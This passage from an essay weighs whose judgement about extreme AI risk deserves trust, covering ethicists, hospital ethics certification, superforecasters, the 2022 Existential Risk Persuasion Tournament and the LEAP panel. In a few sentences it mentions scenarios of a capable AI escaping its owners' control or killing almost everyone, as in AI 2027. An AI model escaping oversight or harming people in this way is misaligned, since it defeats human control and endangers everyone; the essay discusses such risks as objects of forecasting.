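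Experts' interests are often too mixed to favour one view of the risks. *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* included among its authors the chief technology officer of Mobileye, a cofounder of the robotics company Covariant, an adviser to Google DeepMind and a former adviser to OpenAI. Another author had since joined the board of a nonprofit that works on AI policy. People who study the risks also have salaries at stake. Open Philanthropy, a foundation that supports a lot of AI safety work, paid for the AI Impacts survey. An Australian bank paid for the MIT panel and reviewed its design, though Saeri and colleagues say the bank did not influence the results.

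These interests are worth knowing about, but they may explain less than people on either side suppose. If company salaries strongly shaped researchers' views on extinction risk, industry researchers should have given lower estimates than university researchers in the AI Impacts survey, but the two groups' medians were the same.

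## What expertise do ethicists claim, and can it be certified?

Hinton and LeCun argue mostly about what AI systems will be able to do and whether people can control them. AI ethicists and the social scientists who work with them pay more attention to the companies, officials and employers who use the systems. Suppose a welfare office buys a program that wrongly flags some claimants as fraudsters. If caseworkers check every flag, the program wastes some of their time. If the office stops payments automatically and makes appeals difficult, the same program can leave people without money for food. Someone who understands only the program's code can't tell which will happen.

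This is a claim to jurisdiction, in Abbott's sense. If harm depends on institutions and power as well as on models, engineers should not be the only people who assess it.

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns about extreme risks from technology, published an open letter asking AI laboratories to pause the training of their most powerful systems. It cited *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (2021), a well-known paper on the harms of large language models by Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell. The four agreed with some of the letter's recommendations, such as watermarks to help people tell real media from synthetic, but wrote that "fearmongering and AI hype" overshadowed them, according to Fox Business' *Tech experts slam letter calling for AI pause that cited their research*. In *Statement from the listed authors of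 Stochastic Parrots*, published by DAIR, the research institute Gebru founded, they trace the harms of AI to "the acts of people and corporations deploying automated systems". They wanted regulators to focus on transparency, accountability and exploitative labour practices. Mitchell called ignoring active harms "a privilege that some of us don't have" in Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*.

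At a conference that June, Gebru called talk of extinction a diversion by people who were themselves investing heavily in AI companies, according to *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*. Gebru also questioned the credibility of people who had praised AI's potential and then switched to warning about AI. That seems harsh on Hinton, who quit his job at Google over the danger.

Ethicists have a good case that documented harms are better evidence than speculation, but it depends on the question being asked. A company's record of ignoring complaints about a biased product is a good reason to expect it to ignore other warnings, including warnings about extinction. That record is much weaker evidence about whether a far more capable system would try to escape its owners' control. Someone could accept everything the four wrote about corporations and become more worried about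 extinction as a result.

The complaint about distraction is a separate, causal claim. *Examining Popular Arguments* sets it out in steps and finds the causal links unproven. The success of ChatGPT could explain both the talk of extinction and the growth in generative AI investment over the same period, which rose nearly eightfold in a year to $25.2 billion. Some of that money could also go towards fixing present harms. Academics and civil society groups signed the 2023 statement on extinction, as well as technology executives. (One of the paper's authors works for the Future of Life Institute.) These are fair points, but some competition for attention seems likely, because a parliamentary committee that spends an afternoon on extinction can't spend it on welfare software.

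### How far apart are the two groups?

Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, measured how often safety and ethics researchers write papers together. They searched 102,329 papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025 for 114 safety terms and 102 ethics terms, then used a language model to discard irrelevant papers, which left 6,442. They labelled papers that matched only safety terms as safety, those that matched only ethics terms as ethics, and the 609 (9.5%) that matched both as mixed. They labelled each researcher in the same way, based on all of that researcher's papers together.

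Among people with at least two papers, 83.1% of collaborations were within a single group, either safety or ethics. If the 1,233 pure safety authors and 1,003 pure ethics authors had chosen collaborators at random, the share would have been about half, so chance does not explain the separation.

The separation between AI safety and AI ethics researchers is probably less complete than the headline figure of 83.1% within-group collaboration suggests. Roytburg and Miller report that 73.5% of safety authors' collaborations and 68.2% of ethics authors' collaborations stayed within the group. These figures give exactly 83.1% overall if every remaining collaboration joined a safety author to an ethics author. The calculation therefore seems to leave out another 2,328 authors with mixed records, who make up 51% of those with two or more papers. However, a single stray keyword could make an author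 mixed, so many of the 2,328 may have little interest in the other field.

Roytburg and Miller also argue that the connection between AI safety and AI ethics is fragile, because the best-connected 1% of authors lie on 58.0% of the shortest paths between the two fields. But when they shuffled the safety and ethics labels at random, the figure was still 52.9%. Most of the concentration comes from a few prolific people who connect the whole network, whatever they work on.

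They chose not to count citations, which they consider a noisy sign of influence. Their results therefore don't show whether the two groups read each other's work, and people often read papers by rivals they would never write with.

### Facts about harm and judgements about what matters

Ethicists' knowledge of harms is often easy to check. For *Gender Shades* (2018), Joy Buolamwini and Gebru tested commercial programs that guess whether a photograph shows a man or a woman. None misclassified more than 0.8% of lighter-skinned men, but the worst misclassified 34.7% of darker-skinned women. Anyone with a suitable set of labelled photographs could repeat the test, so ethicists can build a track record on questions like this.

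A government can't use a set of photographs to decide whether to spend its next £10 million on repairing such programs or on reducing a small chance of extinction. The decision depends partly on the size of that chance, but also on whether people who don't yet exist count as much as people who do, and whether the victims of an existing injustice have a special claim to help. The last two are moral questions, and someone who is superb at documenting discrimination could be no better than the minister at answering them.

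The philosopher Michael Cholbi has argued that outsiders can't identify the people who are better at moral questions. Moral experts don't need anyone else's advice, and people who do need advice on a hard moral case don't know enough to tell whether it is correct, so they can't tell whether the adviser is an expert. Cholbi calls this the credentials problem. Waiting won't solve it, because no later observation will show whether it was right to value future generations equally, in the way that an eclipse will confirm or refute the prediction in Goldman's example.

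Cholbi (2018) argues in *Why Moral Expertise Needs Moral Theory* that moral experts must know the correct moral theory, or the best one, and draw on it when they give advice. Outsiders can then examine some of the reasons behind the advice, but they also have to know which theory is correct. Utilitarians judge actions by how much wellbeing they produce, and Kantians think some duties hold whatever the consequences, so the two groups would recognise different experts. Cholbi doesn't try to settle which of them is right.

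Other philosophers reply that nobody needs to defer to a moral expert. A minister may like the principle that every possible future life counts equally, until a philosopher points out that it could justify neglecting nearly everyone now alive. The minister can follow that argument and decide whether to keep the principle without taking the philosopher's word for anything. Pointing out such implications is a more modest job than telling governments what is right, and much easier to defend. It also suits a liberal democracy better, because people there, as Cholbi notes, expect to follow experts on science but to reach their own views about how to live.

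*An Empirical Perspective on Moral Expertise* reports a survey of 4,087 philosophers in 96 countries. The vast majority believed that moral expertise exists and that philosophical training helps people acquire it, but they disagreed about what it consists of. Their confidence shouldn't reassure anyone who already doubts philosophers, because it is what one would expect on one of Nguyen's cognitive islands.

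### Testing the ethicists

Cholbi, following the philosopher Julia Driver, notes that "moral expert" can mean someone who makes good moral judgements, someone who behaves well, or someone who understands the nature of morality. These abilities need not go together, just as a fluent French speaker may know little about French grammar. The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel has spent years testing professional ethicists' behaviour and judgements, with discouraging results.

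For *The Moral Behavior of Ethics Professors* (2014), Schwitzgebel and Joshua Rust surveyed ethicists, other philosophers and professors in other subjects. About 60% of the ethicists thought it was morally bad to eat the meat of mammals regularly, compared with 19% of the professors outside philosophy. Yet 37% of the ethicists had eaten such meat at their last evening meal, about the same share as in the other groups. They were also no more likely to vote or to answer students' emails. These findings are embarrassing for ethicists, but they don't show that their advice is bad, since a doctor who smokes can still give good advice about smoking.

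Schwitzgebel and the psychologist Fiery Cushman tested judgement more directly in *Philosophers' Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise and Reflection* (2015). They gave philosophers and other academics versions of the trolley problem, which asks whether it is acceptable to kill one person to save several others from a runaway trolley, and varied the order of the versions. They also described the same choice about a deadly disease in terms of either lives saved or lives lost. Their method avoids the credentials problem because nobody has to know the right answer to a moral puzzle to see that it shouldn't depend on the order of the questions.

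The order and wording of the cases swayed the philosophers as much as the other academics, including philosophers who reported expertise on these very issues, and time to reflect didn't help. Ethicists who advise on AI usually have longer to think, and colleagues who will object, so they may do better at work than in an online experiment. The results are still evidence against trusting a philosopher's quick verdict on strange cases, which are common in debates about superintelligence.

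### How hospital ethicists got an examination

American hospitals have relied on moral advisers for decades, and their attempt to certify them is the closest precedent for certifying AI ethicists. The practice began in 1976, when the New Jersey Supreme Court, ruling on the case of Karen Ann Quinlan, directed hospitals to set up ethics committees to resolve difficult cases before they reached a judge, according to *It's Worth What You Can Sell It for*. *Domains of quality for clinical ethics case consultation* recounts that only 1% of American hospitals reported having such a committee in 1983, but over 90% had one by 1998. The number grew partly because the Joint Commission, which accredits hospitals, began in 1992 to require a "mechanism" for dealing with ethical disputes. Doctors, nurses, social workers, chaplains, lawyers and philosophers did the work, and nobody had to show that any of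 them gave good advice.

The American Society for Bioethics and Humanities (ASBH), the main association in bioethics, opposed turning the field into a profession in 1998, largely because its members came from so many disciplines. By 2010 it was planning to certify clinical ethics consultants (*ASBH goes forward with CEC certification*). The Hastings Center's *Improving the Quality of Clinical Ethics Consultants* (2013) announced a proposed method of assessing them and warned that questionable credentials and uneven practice "may be placing patients at risk". In a pilot, consultants submitted portfolios of their real cases to trained raters. *ASBH to address lack of national standard for ethics consultation* mentions a study that found this feasible, but the permanent programme that followed used a multiple-choice examination instead. In November 2018, 138 people sat the examination and 136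 passed. Those who pass may put HEC-C (Healthcare Ethics Consultant-Certified) after their names.

ASBH's *Healthcare Ethics Consultant-Certified (HEC-C) Examination Candidate Handbook* (2020) sets out the requirements. Candidates needed a bachelor's degree and 400 hours of clinical ethics experience in the previous four years. They had three hours to answer 110 questions, ten of which didn't count. The scored questions fell into four areas:

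- assessment, such as gathering the facts and identifying the ethical question (32%)
- analysis, such as weighing the options and making a recommendation (28%)
- process, such as running meetings and keeping records (27%)
- evaluation and improvement of the service (13%)

A group of experts sets the pass mark by estimating, for each question, the probability that a minimally competent candidate would answer it correctly. If the estimates average 0.7, the pass mark is 70 out of 100, before a statistical adjustment for measurement error. The examination's content came from a study of what consultants already did. It therefore measures how well a newcomer's knowledge matches the practice and opinions of established consultants, which closely matches Goldman's account of a credential. If established consultants give poor advice, this procedure would not reveal it.

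Craig Klugman, a bioethicist with 20 years in the field, tried 15 sample questions for the ethics consultants' certification examination and got 13 right. Klugman writes in *Credentialing Exam is A Battle for Power and Soul of Bioethics* that one of the two wrong answers came from not recognising an acronym for a mediation method that only one institution taught. Klugman concluded that the examination was really about which school of thought would control the field. Felicia Cohn, who chaired the certification commission, maintains in *Update on national certification for individuals who perform ethics consults* that the content isn't based on any institution's programme. Both could be right, since one badly chosen question doesn't show that the whole examination is partisan.

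A more serious objection is that the examination tests knowledge rather than the quality of advice. Claire Horner and three colleagues took it early on and assessed the programme in *What the HEC-C?* (Horner, Childress and colleagues, 2020). In *More Than 300 Clinical Ethicists Have Earned HEC-C Credential* (2020), Horner explained that it sets a minimum standard of knowledge and can't assess clinical skill, empathy or communication. Some employers were already demanding the credential, and Horner worried that they would take it for proof of competence. In Policywise's *What makes a 'good' clinical ethicist?*, Trevor Bibler thought that ethicists who were authoritarian or had no empathy could pass. Bibler also noticed that the 400 hours came from a survey in which the average consultant did about 100 hours of ethics work a year. That measures how much practice people get, which may be quite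 different from how much they need. Bibler still supported the programme and planned to take the examination.

Defenders say that a profession has to start somewhere. "If we waited to get it just right, we'd never start," Daniel Davis, a founding member of the commission, says in *Task Force Aims to Grow HEC-C Program* (2023). They also hope that a credential will persuade hospitals to pay for ethics work instead of treating it as a side job. There is some sign of this in a late 2022 survey of 134 certified consultants, 10% of whom had received a rise, a promotion or both after passing. That shows that employers value the certificate, but it doesn't show whether certification has any bearing on the quality of the advice.

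By June 2023 only 779 people had earned the HEC-C, in a country with more than 27,000 healthcare ethics consultants. Fox's *One Letter Apart* reports 1,010 holders in the public directory in August 2026, though holders can choose not to be listed. Fox, who holds the HEC-C, also describes a rival credential, the HCEC-C, whose only identifiable assessments were open-book course tests. No licensing board decides who may use either set of initials, so hospitals have to find out for themselves what each one means. The HEC-C has independent accreditation, a separate examination and a formally set pass mark, which are good reasons to prefer it. But a credential can have all three without anyone having checked whether patients do better when a certified consultant advises them.

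### Do the consultations help?

Chaplaincy Innovation Lab's *Ethics Training*, a notice promoting the credential, credits the examination with "improving quality of care and patient outcomes". ASBH's *Healthcare Ethics Consultant-Certified Program* more carefully describes the credential as "affirming basic competence".

Researchers have studied the outcomes of ethics consultation, though seldom very rigorously. Bell, Salis and colleagues (2022), in *Clinical ethics consultations*, found 48 studies, 27 of them American. The studies measured very different things, from satisfaction to resource use, and few used a validated measure. *Evaluating the effectiveness of clinical ethics committees* found that users and providers largely reported benefits, but that studies defined success differently.

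*To evaluate the effectiveness of health care ethics consultation* is one of the better studies. Researchers in three surgical intensive care units in Taiwan randomly assigned 62 patients whose care involved uncertainty or a conflict of values to either an ethics consultation or usual care. Patients in the consultation group had shorter stays, and survival was no different. The sample was small, and doctors could override the assignment, which weakens the comparison. The consultants also had doctorates and more than a decade of clinical training, far more than the HEC-C requires.

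A shorter stay isn't even obviously a success. It is good for a patient who didn't want further treatment, and perhaps bad for one whose family felt rushed into a decision. Bell and colleagues accept that values complicate the choice of outcome, but don't think they make measurement impossible. Researchers can ask whether a decision matched the patient's enduring values, or whether it spared the patient pain that everyone involved wanted to avoid.

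None of this research tests the certificate itself. That would require comparing the cases of certified and uncertified consultants, while adjusting for the fact that certified ones probably work in richer hospitals. Such a study looks feasible, since about a thousand consultants are certified and many more are not, but there seems to be no published example. An exam for AI ethicists could use the same format as the hospital one to test knowledge of documented harms, but it would be much harder to find out whether those who passed gave better advice about extinction.

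## Do accurate short-term forecasts vouch for views of distant risks?

Forecasters, unlike ethicists, can be scored on their accuracy. If a forecaster gives a 70% chance that a government will fall by June, anyone can check in July whether it did. After a few hundred such questions the forecaster has a track record, which Goldman thought might be the best evidence a layperson can get. Some forecasters with excellent records have also estimated the chance that AI will cause human extinction by 2100, and their figure is far below that of AI specialists. How much their records should count here depends on whether skill at short-term forecasting carries over to questions about distant risks.

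### How someone becomes a superforecaster

Between 2011 and 2015, IARPA, an agency that funds research for the US intelligence services, ran a tournament in which teams estimated the probabilities of world events, such as leadership turnover in Russia and Zimbabwe. The Good Judgment Project, which Philip Tetlock helped lead, won. *Forecasting Tournaments* (2014) reports that the project's best methods of combining forecasts were on the right side of 50/50 for 86.2% of daily forecasts. They beat the simple average of a control group by 60% and the other teams by 40%.

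Tetlock and colleagues called the most accurate 2% of forecasters superforecasters. People can now also earn the title through the company Good Judgment Inc, which runs open tournaments and certifies a small number of participants, according to Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*. Both groups earn the title by forecasting accurately, which gives it a firmer basis than the hospital ethicists' certificate.

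Tournaments often use the Brier score, which squares the gap between the stated probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. Someone who gave 70% to an event that happened scores 0.09, and someone who gave it 30% scores 0.49. A forecaster who always answers 50% scores 0.25.

Superforecasters claim authority over subjects they have not studied because they think much of the skill lies in method. Dan Mayland, a professional superforecaster, explained the method to the institute using a question about what share of US ride-hailing trips would be in self-driving cars by 2027. Mayland first checked the definitions and whether the current figure of 0.27% had been calculated in the same way as the figure that would settle the question. Mayland then looked at the growth rates of the leading company and of earlier technologies,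 and finally imagined having been badly wrong and asked why. Giving more weight to regulation and manufacturing led Mayland to forecast 2.2%, compared with 7.3% for the median expert.

A second question shows the method's strengths and limits more clearly. It concerned the chance that AI would solve, or substantially help solve, one of the Millennium Prize Problems in mathematics by 2027, 2030 and 2040. Mayland noticed that the Clay Mathematics Institute, which awards the prizes, waits at least two years after a solution appears, and so gave only 2% for 2027. In November 2026 AI helped prove the Riemann hypothesis, one of the seven problems. Mayland's 2% should still score very well because the two-year wait will end after the deadline, but somebody who had read the rules and knew nothing about AI could have earned the same score.

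Mayland's forecast for 2030 was 40%, about twice the median of both the experts and the other superforecasters, and it now looks like the better forecast. The biggest influence on Mayland's forecast was a remark by Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, that his company might be a year and a half from solving one of the problems. Mayland had to decide whether to believe Hassabis, which is the position Goldman's layperson is in. Superforecasters may be unusually good at making such judgements, though doing so is much harder when the question is extinction.

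### The 2022 tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute, which Tetlock helps to run, brought together 89 superforecasters and 80 experts for the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022. The experts included 32 specialists in AI, 12 in biological risks, 12 in nuclear weapons, 9 in climate, and 15 who studied threats to humanity in general. Analysts had chosen the experts by reputation, based on their publications and work history.

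The economist Ezra Karger, who helped run the tournament, described its four stages to Rodriguez and Harris (2024), in *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*. Participants first forecast alone, then revised their forecasts in separate teams of superforecasters and experts. The organisers then merged the teams so that superforecasters and experts had to argue with each other, and finally each team saw the other teams' conclusions. Participants wrote more than five million words explaining their forecasts.

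The organisers could not easily reward accurate forecasts about 2100. Three months before the tournament started, Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) had themselves warned in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* that forecasting tournaments suit existential risk badly because feedback is so slow. For questions beyond 2030, the organisers therefore rewarded people for predicting one another's forecasts, a method that *Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021) had tested on shorter-term questions. The organisers also gave prizes for good explanations.

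The median forecasts come from Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with the institute, and from Karger's interview.

| By 2100 | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| AI causes human extinction, or leaves fewer than 5,000 people | 0.38% (88 people) | 3% (29 AI experts) |
| AI kills more than 10% of people within five years | 2.13% (88 people) | 12% (30 AI experts) |
| Extinction from any cause | 1% | 6% (all experts) |
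| More than 10% of people die within five years, from any cause | 9% | 20% (all experts) |

Four months of argument hardly changed participants' minds. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, suggest that participants looked for evidence that confirmed what they already thought, and did so more freely when the result was less likely to embarrass them. The researchers also found that the people most worried about AI made especially extreme forecasts about the distant future, but not the near future, and overestimated how worried others were.

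Opinions within each group were not independent. About 42% of the experts had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with only 9% of the superforecasters, and many people in that movement regard AI as one of the most serious dangers people face. Hadshar points out that the superforecasters are a fairly small social group who have spent a lot of time discussing forecasts with one another.

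### Scoring the forecasts that have come due

By September 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute knew the outcomes of 38 of the tournament's 172 questions. It gives the results in *What did forecasters get right and wrong*. Both groups had underestimated AI, the superforecasters by more. The table shows the probability each group gave to what happened on four tests of AI. MATH consists of competition mathematics problems, MMLU of multiple-choice questions in dozens of subjects, and QuALITY of questions about long passages of text.

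| What happened | Domain experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| AI's score on MATH | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| AI's score on MMLU | 25% | 7.2% |
| AI's score on QuALITY | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

The four results in the table are modest evidence that the experts understood AI progress better, worth perhaps 2 or 4 to 1. If the results were independent, multiplying their ratios would give odds of about 65 to 1. But all four depended on language models improving much faster than people expected in the months before ChatGPT came out. Anyone who foresaw that would have done well on every row, so the evidence is closer to a single surprise than to four independent results.

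Green technology, by contrast, advanced more slowly than both groups expected, and the experts' forecasts were further off. The experts expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024 and the superforecasters expected $4.50, but the actual price was $7.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, while the experts had forecast 0.60 million and the superforecasters 0.32 million. If superforecasters generally expect slow change, that would explain why they did worse than the experts on AI and better on climate.

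The two groups were about equally accurate across all 38 questions. The gap between the most and least accurate groups in the tournament was 0.18 standard deviations, which could be due to chance. Both did far better than a sample of educated members of the public, who scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant.

Individual forecasters failed to beat two simple rules, one that predicted no change and one that extended the current trend. Many questions concerned unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that move slowly, which favoured these rules. The median of everyone's forecasts was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical individual's. There is weak evidence that this median beat the no-change rule, and none that it beat the trend rule.

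Whether these results validate the forecasters depends on what they are compared with. A minister choosing between a superforecaster and a well-read member of the public should prefer the superforecaster. But on these questions, a minister who could extend a past trend would have gained nothing by consulting either kind of specialist. That method can't be used for extinction, because there is no past trend to extend.

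Superforecasters were also too cautious about AI in other contests. The computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt commissioned forecasts of AI's test scores from 2021 to 2023. According to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), superforecasters from the company Hypermind underestimated progress the most. Steinhardt's own predictions and the combined forecast of users of Metaculus, a public forecasting site, were the best calibrated. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) says instead that experts did even worse than forecasters, but in the sentence it quotes as support, Steinhardt says only that progress outran what forecasters expected. The first account is more specific and fits the 2022 tournament better.

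### What a missing correlation can show

For anyone choosing an adviser, the institute's most important result was that people who had been more accurate on the 38 questions did not give systematically higher or lower estimates of long-run risk. All the correlations were close to zero, and none was statistically significant.

Within the tournament, forecasting skill was not correlated with how likely people thought extinction was. This undermines the popular argument that extinction is unlikely because superforecasters, who are the best forecasters, think so. It doesn't support the worried experts either.

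The result is much weaker as evidence that no connection exists. If nearly all 169 participants had scores, the margin of error on a correlation near zero would be about 0.15 either way, so the study should have detected a strong relationship but could have missed a modest one. For the AI experts alone, whose views on AI matter most here, the margin would be about 0.37.

Luck also makes any such link harder to detect. If only a quarter of the variation in people's scores on these questions reflected lasting skill, a true correlation of 0.3 between skill and beliefs about risk would appear as 0.15, which would be hard to distinguish from zero in a sample of this size.

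The participants were also unusually accurate forecasters, which can hide a relationship that holds more widely. Similarly, height greatly improves a person's chances of becoming a professional basketball player, but the tallest professionals are not reliably the best scorers.

Many of the short-term questions rewarded anyone who kept predicting that nothing dramatic would happen, and few were about AI. Karger and Rosenberg's finding about the most worried participants is also relevant, because if two people disagree wildly about 2100 but give similar answers about 2024, nothing that happens in 2024 can show which of them is right.

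Even a strong correlation between short-term accuracy and views of extinction risk would have been hard to interpret. If the most accurate forecasters had all thought extinction very unlikely, a habit of expecting little change could explain both their good scores and their low estimates. That habit works well in most years but would be badly wrong in the year of a catastrophe.

### A panel that keeps answering

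In June 2025 the institute began the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which surveys the same people about AI every month. Its white paper, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), presents the panel as a way to give policymakers quantified beliefs. The panel began with 76 computer scientists, 76 people from the AI industry, 68 economists and 119 policy specialists, along with 60 superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the public. The institute chose the experts largely for their standing. For example, 30 of the 41 professors among the computer scientists came from top-20 institutions. Researchers can therefore use LEAP to test, over several years, whether people with high standing in their field make more accurate forecasts about AI.

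So far, the experts' field seems to make little difference to what they predict. The institute compared the four kinds of expert with each other on each question, and 32 of the 408 comparisons showed a significant difference, when about 20 would be expected by chance.

Early results on accuracy resemble the tournament's. In a survey that closed on 20 December 2025, the median expert predicted that the best AI score on a set of hard programming problems would be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*. A reader commented on the article that the set contained only 15 problems, so the model had solved five, and earlier models had solved three between them. The forecast was clearly too low, but the improvement was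 smaller than the percentages make it seem.

In the eighth survey, held in April and May 2026, experts and superforecasters predicted the length of software task that AI would be able to complete 80% of the time by the end of the year. The evaluation group METR measures this length in hours of a human expert's time. The record was 1.5 hours when the survey opened. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) reports that experts expected 3.4 hours and superforecasters 3.5. Before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3.1 hours for Anthropic's Mythos.

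Superforecasters are no longer the more sceptical group on every question. They expected AI to manage eight-hour tasks by 2028, two years earlier than the experts did. Both groups gave an 80% chance that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that artificial general intelligence (AGI) exists, which means roughly AI that outperforms 90% of professionals at nearly all desk work for a comparable price. If that happens, the median expert expects it in 2050 and the median superforecaster in 2047. When the institute repeated a 2025 question about how much AI will have changed society by 2040, the superforecasters raised their answers about twice as much as the experts did. Good forecasters should revise their forecasts after being surprised, but this also means that the superforecasters' low extinction estimate from 2022 is out of date.

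The institute initially misreported one of LEAP's best-known results. Panellists read descriptions of slow, moderate and rapid progress in AI by 2030, then estimated what percentage of the panel would choose each description as the best match at the end of 2030. On average, experts predicted that 23% of the panel would choose rapid progress, but the institute announced this as a 23% chance of rapid progress.

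Bouchard (2025), in *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey*, objected that a predicted share of votes is not a probability. Someone who answers 23% could be certain that 23% of the panel will choose rapid progress, and so give it no chance of winning the vote. Someone else could give the same answer because they think there is a 23% chance that the whole panel will choose it. Bouchard also complained that even the "slow" description included AI handling about half of all day-long freelance programming jobs, which may have nudged people towards expecting more.

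Connacher Murphy, who co-wrote the report, agreed to add that the descriptions were only the best match, but defended the use of probabilities, arguing that the panel's later judgement would settle the question. By early December 2025 the institute had gone further and reworded the report, which now says that the average expert expects 23% of panellists to choose rapid progress. The complaint about the slow scenario is more subjective, since Murphy noted that some people thought AI had already reached it.

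LEAP has also asked when AI will forecast better than superforecasters. After the Forecasting Research Institute summarised the answers in February 2026, Good Judgment, which has an obvious interest in the matter, objected in *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* (2026) that "bullish" was the wrong word for the superforecasters' views. By July, several AI systems were statistically level with superforecasters on short-run questions, according to the institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. However, that comparison relies on human forecasts from 2024, and *AI forecasting in 2026* (2026) describes another leaderboard on which professionals still led individual AI systems.

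Even if computer programs come to match human forecasters, few ministers would accept a program's estimate of the chance of human extinction just because it was good at predicting share prices and elections. They would want to know how it reached the estimate. There seems to be little reason to question a person with the same record any less.

### Are such probabilities fit for policy?

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that governments should not rely on these probabilities at all. They consider three ways to estimate the risk. Insurers can count past cases, but there are no past cases of AI destroying humanity or of anything much like it. Scientists can sometimes calculate a risk from a well-tested theory, but nobody has such a theory of AI. That leaves personal judgement, and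 they think a forecasting record can't show that someone's judgement about rare, unprecedented events is reliable.

The Brier score barely penalises large relative errors about rare events. A forecaster who says 3% when the true chance is 0.38% loses on average about 0.0007 points per question. One who says 60% when the true chance is 70% loses 0.01, about fifteen times as much. People can therefore become superforecasters while being wrong about rare events by a factor of eight. Karger told Rodriguez and Harris that most of the evidence on how to elicit forecasts comes from questions whose true answers lie between 20% and 80%.

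Estimates of very small probabilities also depend heavily on how the question is asked. In a survey that Bouchard cites, members of the public gave a median 5% chance of human extinction by 2100 when they answered in percentages. When they answered in the form "1 in X", after seeing examples such as the chance of being struck by lightning, the median was 1 in 15 million, which is 750,000 times smaller. Specialists and superforecasters are more used to probabilities, so their answers would presumably vary less, but even a much smaller effect would be enough to obscure the difference between 3% and 0.38%.

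In answer to the general objection, Karger argues that officials who hold hearings on extinction are already assuming the risk is big enough to matter, and those who ignore it are assuming the opposite. If they write down a number, other people can at least see where they disagree. This is a good defence of asking for numbers, but it doesn't show that any of them is accurate enough to justify a particular law.

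Some decisions don't require that much accuracy. The tournament's organisers asked participants how they would divide an extra $10,000, or the time of 100 new researchers, among different threats to humanity. Hadshar reports that both groups gave AI the largest share, even though their estimates of extinction risk differed eightfold. But when asked how to spend $50 billion if nobody had yet spent anything, the superforecasters put nuclear weapons first after the tournament. Narayanan and Kapoor likewise favour policies that make sense across a wide range of estimates. Their argument is strongest for expensive or restrictive measures that would be worthwhile at 3% and wasteful at 0.38%, because a government would have to know which estimate to believe.

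### What if the answers arrive soon?

LEAP's median of 2050 looks very late to some forecasters. The AI Futures Project, a research group that publishes scenarios of AI development, sharply shortened its forecasts in its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* of November 2026. All its authors now think that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, unless people deliberately slow development. Before the update, even the author with the shortest timeline had given only a 50% chance of this happening before 2029. Sentinel, another forecasting group, moved its forecast for superhuman AI from 2031 to about 2028, according to Nextgov/FCW.

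If these groups are right, it won't take decades to find out who understood the pace of AI. The definitions differ, but forecasts of 2027 and 2050 are so far apart that the next few years should count against one of them. Some of the tournament's questions come due in 2030. One asks whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will affirm by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%, according to the institute.

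Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, already has a reputation for foresight. In 2021 he published *What 2026 Looks Like*, a year-by-year story about AI that readers can compare with events, and admirers regard it as remarkably prescient. Such a comparison deserves some caution, because many people write about the future and others remember the ones who turn out right. Karger recalled that after the pandemic began, some people said they had seen it coming, but no systematic survey existed to show how many others had tried and failed. A fair check would also compare the story with a simple trend line, which was enough to match the best forecasts in the tournament.

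More importantly, the story stops in 2026, before any catastrophe. *AI 2027*, which Kokotajlo and colleagues published in 2025, goes further and has two endings. In one, companies race ahead and AI kills almost everyone, and in the other they slow down and people keep control. The events are the same in both until a point in 2027, so a forecaster could predict all of those shared events correctly without helping readers judge which ending to expect.

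The tournament's follow-up survey gives a rough measure of how much of the disagreement is about the pace of AI. Among those who answered it, superforecasters had given a 0.225% chance of extinction from AI by 2100 and the experts 2%, a ninefold gap. When asked to assume that AGI would arrive by 2070, the superforecasters raised their figure to 1% and the experts raised theirs to 6%, a sixfold gap. The gap narrowed to threefold when they were asked to assume a huge burst of economic growth instead of AGI. By their own figures, superforecasters who accept that they were wrong about AI's progress should therefore raise their estimates of extinction risk several times over, but they would still be less worried than the experts.

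The rest of the gap concerns what happens once very capable AI exists, such as whether it would try to harm people and whether people could stop it. In a later project by the Forecasting Research Institute, worried experts and sceptics, most of them superforecasters, disagreed even more. The worried experts gave a 20% chance of an existential catastrophe by 2100, and the sceptics gave 0.12%. Yet both groups thought AI would almost certainly surpass people at most economically useful thinking by then.

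Forecasters who give a high chance of catastrophe within a few years can be tested. If someone gives a 50% chance of catastrophe by 2030 and none has happened by 2031, the odds that this person is a better guide than a rival who gave almost no chance should fall by half. The forecasters who said 3% and 0.38% by 2100 face no such test, since both expect humanity to survive.

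## What tests can replace an outcome that cannot be checked?

A proxy test checks people on something that has an answer now, instead of an outcome that nobody can check yet. Researchers have developed four kinds that might help a minister decide whose view of 2100 to trust. Researchers can weight experts by their answers to other questions, pay forecasters to predict each other's forecasts, have opponents work together, or ask which nearer events should change people's minds.

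### Questions with known answers

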